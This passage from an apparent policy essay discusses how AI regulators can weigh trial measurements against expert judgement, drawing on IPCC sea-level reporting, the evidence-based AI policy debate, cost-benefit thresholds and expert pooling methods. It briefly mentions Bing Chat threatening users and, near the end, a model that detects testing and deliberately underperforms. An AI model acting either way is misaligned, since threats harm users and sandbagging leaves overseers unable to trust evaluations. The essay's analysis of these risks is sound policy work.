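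The tests themselves would transfer much less well. Software that reads brain scans has one purpose, and doctors can establish whether each patient was bleeding. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and for many of its dangers there is no correct answer to compare its output with. Its maker can't know which abilities an update will add, so a plan that lists the intended changes may miss the important one. Unlike scan-reading software, a general-purpose model also has to withstand criminals who keep trying new requests until one works, so a safeguard that passed its agreed test in January may fail in March without any update to the model.

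### Ice sheets and the high-end case

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has faced conflicting projections of sea level from models and experts. Scientists understand fairly well how much the oceans will expand as they warm, but they know much less about how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will break up, because no one has watched an ice sheet collapse.

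In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. It left out future rapid changes in ice flow because it had no good basis for estimating them. The IPCC stated this clearly, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 0.59 metres for the worst case, even though the range in effect counted the least understood danger as zero.

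Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues tried to fill the gap with structured elicitation in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), the study whose seed questions had shown how often ice specialists' ranges were too narrow. They weighted the specialists' estimates by performance and got a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 0.51 metres by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C, with a 5% chance of more than 1.78 metres. Under very high emissions, the models that the IPCC trusted most gave medians of 0.13 metres for Greenland and 0.12 metres for Antarctica, which together are about half the specialists' figure.

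The IPCC did not choose between them or average them in its 2021 report. It based its main projections on processes in which it had at least medium confidence, and published another set that added the experts' estimates and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. It labelled the second set "low confidence". For very high emissions, the total rise by 2100, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014, was:

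| Projection | Median | Central range (17th to 83rd percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence processes only | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Low-confidence processes included | 0.88 m | 0.63–1.60 m |

The median barely changes, but the top of the range increases by more than half a metre. The summary for policymakers adds that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out". The IPCC gave no probability for such a rise because that would have required a probability for the disputed processes.

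Because the IPCC keeps the two sets apart, a town planning a car park near the beach can use the main range, while engineers designing a flood barrier to last a century can prepare for the high-end case. If the IPCC had blended the two, neither group could have told how much of the result came from models the IPCC trusted and how much from opinion. New evidence can also change one set without changing the other. In 2024, Morlighem and colleagues simulated the Thwaites Glacier in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century*, and found that it would probably not collapse through ice cliff instability before 2100. This weakens one reason for the high-end case but doesn't change the main projections.

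The drawback is that readers may ignore anything labelled "low confidence", because it is easy to mistake a label about the quality of the evidence for a statement that the outcome is unlikely. The main range also excludes some possible outcomes. The IPCC calls it "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, so there could be about a one-in-six chance of a higher rise even without accounting for collapsing cliffs.

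A report on an AI model could use the same layout. Its main estimate would include only the steps for which trials or records exist, and a separate high-end case would add what specialists fear about the other steps, with their reasons. In the invented example of the 50 criminal groups, the main estimate would be $40 million a year and the high-end case $80 million. A regulator who saw both would know that the higher figure depended on a guess about the number of groups.

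However, the IPCC's main range is credible because it comes from physical models. These are constrained by laws such as conservation of mass, and modellers can compare their results with satellite measurements and traces of ancient coastlines. A model of AI misuse has no such constraints, so its main estimate might deserve little more confidence than its high-end case. Criminals may also respond to a better filter on one AI model by switching to another, whereas a higher sea wall won't make a glacier melt faster.

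The IPCC also only has to describe the risk, so it can publish both sets of projections and leave each government to decide how high to build. A regulator reviewing an AI model has to either allow the release or stop it, even if the main estimate is below the threshold and the high-end case is above it.

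## Which should prevail when measurements and experts disagree?

If a regulator's main estimate is below the threshold but its high-end estimate is above it, the regulator must decide how much proof a restriction needs. AI researchers have argued about this since at least 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

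### Waiting for evidence

Shortly before the veto, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence of risk. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also wanted research on AI's marginal risk.

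The case for this view is that a restriction has definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits. A regulator who acts on alarm alone may withhold a model from people who would use it to defend computer networks, or write a rule against the wrong danger and find it hard to repeal. Asking about marginal risk also improves expert judgement, because an expert has to explain what risk the model adds.

One objection to waiting for evidence is that evidence of the worst harms may arrive only when the harm does. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed at the time that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that models could ever be catastrophic. They implied that lawmakers should leave such risks alone until they knew more.

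The California report of 2025 partly answers this objection. Bommasani and colleagues accept prediction as evidence, noting that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics. We have no comparable theory for predicting what a criminal group will do with a better chatbot, so an expert's forecast of that deserves much less confidence.

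### The case against a high standard

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can make evidence harder to get. If a regulator can act only on strong evidence, a developer may be better off not testing for harm. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put risks in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong.

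The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, so the record was not strong evidence of safety.

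Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation by stressing scientific doubt. They add that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had company affiliations that it did not list. Readers should know this, but it doesn't make the statement's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited because, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges, some AI company leaders emphasise the dangers of their own products, though perhaps partly to persuade governments that only they can manage those dangers.

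*Pitfalls* distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the US federal government one.

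Developers may object that these duties are a burden and will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this, and that any stricter rule would follow from what lawmakers had learned. A more serious problem is that industry evidence can never reassure someone who distrusts all of it. A regulator could avoid this by asking who was able to produce the missing evidence. If the developer could have run a test cheaply and didn't, the gap should count against it, but if nobody knows how to run the test, the regulator can't infer anything about the developer from the gap.

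The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. The 2024 statement supports more transparency and suggests that a registry of capable models might help. Casper and colleagues don't claim that weak evidence justifies every ban. Both leave open how to treat a particular model while the evidence is missing.

### Bottlenecks and resilience

Two signatories of the 2024 statement have since helped develop a different view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on people and organisations, which change slowly. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs would still have to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's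 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, on which AI has progressed fast, and open-ended work. In their early trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. If they are right about the gap, a large gain on a test may change the risk very little. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think restricting one would achieve little. They would put more effort into *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which helps whichever model an attacker uses.

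A regulator can include a country's resilience in a risk assessment. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to an AI-related risk, how well it could cope and how well it could adapt. A model that is too dangerous for one country could then be acceptable in another because its hospitals keep offline backups.

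However, not all the bottlenecks that slow useful work also slow crime. A hospital needs training, budgets and approval before it can use a new system, while an extortion gang needs only a few members willing to try it. Resilience also takes years to build, but a developer can release a model tomorrow. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. On this view, a temporary restriction is easier to defend if somebody uses the time to patch software or improve DNA order screening.

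### A rule for the decision

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning offers a way to decide about a particular model. The regulator should restrict it if

added probability of harm × loss the restriction would avoid > cost of restricting

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Keeping the model as an online service for another year would cost the developer and its users $50 million, and the attack that experts fear would do $20 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if publishing the weights now would raise the chance of the attack that year by more than 0.25 percentage points ($50 million divided by $20 billion), for example from 0.1% to 0.4%.

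The cost has to include benefits that people miss out on, such as faster medical research. The loss can include deaths if the regulator is willing to put a dollar value on them. US agencies have used roughly $13 million for each death avoided, which would value 1,500 deaths at about $20 billion.

Several arguments in the debate are really about the numbers in this rule, and each one moves the threshold:

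| Assumption | Added probability needed to justify a restriction |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.25 percentage points |
| Attackers could switch to a rival model, so the restriction would avoid only half the loss | 0.5 points |
| Better defences would limit the damage to $5 billion | 1 point |
| Many laboratories need the weights, so the restriction would cost $500 million | 2.5 points |
| The attack would do $200 billion of damage | 0.025 points |

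Experts can disagree widely without affecting the decision. If their estimates of the added probability range from 0.3 to 6 points, the highest is 20 times the lowest, but all of them support the restriction in the original example. Estimates ranging from 0.01 to 0.2 points also differ by a factor of 20, and all of them support publication.

The disagreement matters when the range includes the threshold. Suppose half the panel says 0.05 points and the other half says 1 point. The regulator can decide without knowing which half is right. The restriction is worthwhile if the worried half has at least a 21% chance of being right, because 21% of 1 plus 79% of 0.05 is about 0.25, the threshold. A panel's average can describe its members' beliefs poorly, but the regulator needs an average for this calculation, weighted by each group's chance of being right.

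The rule works badly for the very largest losses. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the $50 million restriction is worthwhile once the change adds a one in 200,000 chance of it. No expert can reliably tell one in 200,000 from one in two million, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could justify almost any restriction. For such losses the demand for evidence is reasonable, and a regulator should at least require a plausible route to the harm, with some support for each step.

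Even for smaller losses, the probability is the hardest number to estimate. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in 2024 and also ran a public consultation. One consultation participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The experts strongly agreed that a developer whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before release (an average of 1.49 on a scale from −2 to 2). They also agreed that the developer should report the breach, but not on what else the developer should do. The calculation is therefore better as a check on a regulator's reasoning than as an automatic trigger.

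### When a short restriction is worth its cost

A regulator can also restrict a model for a few months while someone runs a trial, but this makes sense only if the trial could change the decision. If every plausible result would leave the added probability below 0.25 points, the delay limits use of the model without any benefit.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model gives attackers real help. If it does, publishing its weights would add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk; otherwise, publishing would add 0.05 points. The expected increase is 0.24 points, just below the threshold, so the basic rule favours publication. The expected loss over the year is $48 million.

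Now suppose a trial would take three months and cost $2 million. The restriction costs $12.5 million over that time. If the trial shows that the model helps attackers, the regulator continues the restriction, and otherwise it allows publication. The value of this plan depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting real help:

| Choice | Expected total cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $48 million |
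| Restrict for the whole year | $50 million |
| Restrict for three months, with a trial that is always right | $28 million |
| The same, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm | $34 million |
| The same, with 39% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm | $43 million |

A good trial saves $14 million after the regulator pays for the trial and the delay. The weak trial, whose power to detect a doubling of novices' success is the same as that of the Active Site laboratory trial, saves only $5 million. With 80% power, the plan stops being worthwhile if the trial takes more than about ten months, and Active Site needed more than a year including preparation.

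Unlike published weights, an online service can be withdrawn later, so the regulator should usually let people use it during the trial. Even if the service were as dangerous as published weights, three months of use would carry an expected loss of $12 million, slightly less than the cost of the restriction. Filters and monitoring would probably make the loss much lower.

These figures exclude harm after the first year. People can keep using published weights indefinitely, so counting later years would strengthen the case for waiting.

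### A large measured gain and unworried experts

Suppose a large trial finds that 28% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a new model, compared with 7% without it. A panel of biologists reads the result and still thinks the risk has hardly changed.

The estimate of how much the model helps novices with that task should come from the trial. Experts have often underestimated what models can do, so a general feeling that chatbots are not that good is no reason to discount a fourfold improvement in a well-run trial. But the biologists may be right about the risk if something else stops novices from causing harm.

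The regulator can calculate how much the decision depends on novices' share of the risk. If the chance of a $20 billion attack is 0.1% a year without the model and novices account for a third of it, quadrupling their success rate adds 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the 0.25 needed to justify the $50 million restriction. Novices would have to account for at least 83% of the risk to reach that threshold. If the biologists think the share is near a third, their lack of worry is consistent with the trial.

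Experts who doubt that a measured gain raises the risk of harm should have to name the obstacle that would prevent it. If they say that companies would refuse to make the necessary DNA, an agency can test that by placing suspicious orders and seeing whether companies fill them. If they can't name an obstacle, the measured gain should carry more weight, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards while someone looks for one. Adding a filter to an online service usually costs far less than $50 million, so a much smaller added risk would justify it.

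A gain on a written test should get less weight than one in a laboratory. The Active Site result supports the experts who doubted that the novices' gains in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues would carry over to laboratory work.

### A null trial and alarmed experts

The Active Site trial is also an example of the opposite conflict. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from the models, but many biosecurity specialists continued to worry.

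The trial's 95% interval allows for at most a 2.62-fold increase in novices' success. If the baseline is again 0.1% and novices' share is again a third, that increase would add about 0.05 percentage points, far below the threshold. On these figures, the trial settles the question for novices using those models, even though it can't rule out a doubling. If the baseline were 1% a year, the same increase would add 0.54 points, and the trial would not settle the question.

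The experts may be worried about people with more training, and the trial offers little evidence about them. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of models on the cell-growing task differed for participants with more biology experience, and found no sign that it did (p = 0.27). But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. A comparison among beginners can't show how much a model helps a trained virologist, so for trained people the experts' estimates should carry more weight than the null result.

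The regulator should still ask what the alarm is based on. During the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it helped. Specialists who have never used the models for laboratory work could make the same mistake as the participants without models. Someone who has watched a trained colleague use a model to solve a real problem has better grounds for concern.

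The consequences of each error also matter. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so if experts are alarmed about a release, it may be worth delaying it a few months to run a trial with trained participants. If their alarm is about an online service with good monitoring, the null result is a reasonable basis for allowing the service until better evidence arrives.

### Experts who are split

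Sometimes there is no relevant measurement and the experts disagree among themselves. Lohn describes a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%.

How the estimates are combined can decide the outcome. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%. Logarithmic pooling, which Lohn recommends when experts have interpreted the same evidence differently, gives about 1.8%. It takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities, does the same for the chances of no catastrophe, and rescales the two results to add up to one. If the threshold for action were 5%, a regulator using the average would act, but one using the pooled figure would not. A regulator should therefore choose the method before seeing the answers, or publish both results.

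Yager's rule instead counts contradiction between experts as ignorance. For the two experts with opposite views, it gives 27% for a material increase, 27% against and 46% ignorance, compared with only 14% ignorance under Dempster's rule. Yager's result is more useful to a regulator here because it shows how little the panel has settled.

Neither group deserves more weight just because it is more alarmed or more senior. The regulator needs to find out where they disagree. In a related study that Lohn cites, the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics expected sweeping change to come slowly. More test scores would probably not settle that difference, but they might settle a disagreement about a single step of an attack.

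If nothing can settle the disagreement in time, the decision should depend on how bad each error would be. In the example with the 21% break-even point, a regulator who couldn't choose between the two groups would give each a 50% chance of being right, and so would restrict the model. If the restriction cost $500 million instead, the risk would have to rise by at least 2.5 points to justify it, and even the worried group estimates a rise of only 1 point.

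### An old trial and a new model

In December 2026, a regulator's laboratory evidence on novices comes from a trial of mid-2025 models. The regulator's expert advisers may have used the new model for only a week.

An old null result goes out of date faster than an old positive one. If a 2025 model helped novices, a more capable successor probably helps them at least as much, unless its developer has removed the ability or added better safeguards. If the 2025 model did not help, the successor still might. The regulator should therefore treat an old positive result as a rough minimum for how much the new model helps, but should not treat an old null result as a maximum. In either case, better defences may have reduced the harm that such help leads to.

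Expert judgement should count for more than the old null result here, but a quick test can inform that judgement. Specialists could give both models the questions on which the old one misled participants. If the new model makes the same mistakes, the old result is still relevant. If it corrects most of them, as models from 2026 have begun to do in DNA assembly, the specialists should estimate a range for how many more participants would now succeed, and the regulator should use that range until someone repeats the trial.

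The old figure for people working without AI models is still usable, so an expert who wants to replace it needs a specific reason, such as a new instructional video that makes the work much easier.

### Rules for using both

Some of the rules a regulator could adopt come from published proposals, and others are inferences from the evidence and from practice in other fields.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
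| Require strong evidence of risk before making highly committal policy | Proposal by Bommasani and colleagues |
| Agree in advance which findings would lead to which response | Proposal by Bommasani and colleagues |
| Don't delay process rules because evidence is thin | Proposal by Casper and colleagues |
| Choose thresholds that outsiders can verify | Experts' view in the survey by Schuett and colleagues |
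| Ask experts separately about the evidence for and against a harm | Proposal by Lohn |
| Compare the added expected loss with the cost of restricting | Inference, from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning |
| Let measurements decide within the conditions tested | Inference |
| Let judgement decide how far a result applies beyond those conditions | Inference |
| State the measurements and the judgements before merging them | Inference, from the way climate scientists reported on ice sheets |
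| Give every decision an expiry date | Inference, from time limits in existing codes and bills |

Agreeing in advance how to respond to a finding is the most practical of the published proposals, because people can accept it while disagreeing about how likely that finding is. A developer that is sure its model can't help novices expects to lose nothing by promising to keep the weights private if a trial shows a threefold increase.

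A rule that measurements prevail within the conditions tested stops a confident expert from dismissing a good trial. But the rule would mislead a regulator who looked only at whether the result was statistically significant, because experts still have to judge every effect the trial could not rule out. The rule also fails if a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

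Letting judgement decide everything else gives experts a lot of power, because every real attack differs from every trial in some way. An expert who wants to set a result aside should have to name the difference, estimate its effect and describe an observation that would prove the estimate wrong. For example, an expert might say that the new model can diagnose a failed cell culture from a photograph, so they expect success to rise from 5% to 15%. A later trial could test that estimate. Saying only that the new model is much better would not be enough, because it gives no estimate to test.

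A regulator that states the measurements and expert judgements separately must still combine them, but others can see how it does so. Suppose the measured steps alone imply an added risk of 0.05 percentage points, and the experts' fears about the other steps raise it to 0.6. If the threshold for a restriction is 0.25 percentage points, a restriction is justified when the higher figure has at least a 36% chance of being right. The regulator can publish and defend that percentage, and critics can challenge it directly.

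Expiry dates protect against relying on old evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend in the California report that policymakers be able to update thresholds or replace the metrics behind them. But expiry dates also give developers and agencies a reason to stall. If a restriction ends automatically, a developer can gain by delaying a trial, and if a permission ends automatically, an agency can stop a model by doing nothing. A reasonable answer is to set the default against whoever causes the delay. A restriction would continue if the developer had refused access for a trial, and a permission would continue if the agency had failed to review the results in time.

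Letting a permission expire cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so permission to publish them is the only decision in which the regulator has to allow for everything that later tools and better techniques might add to the model.
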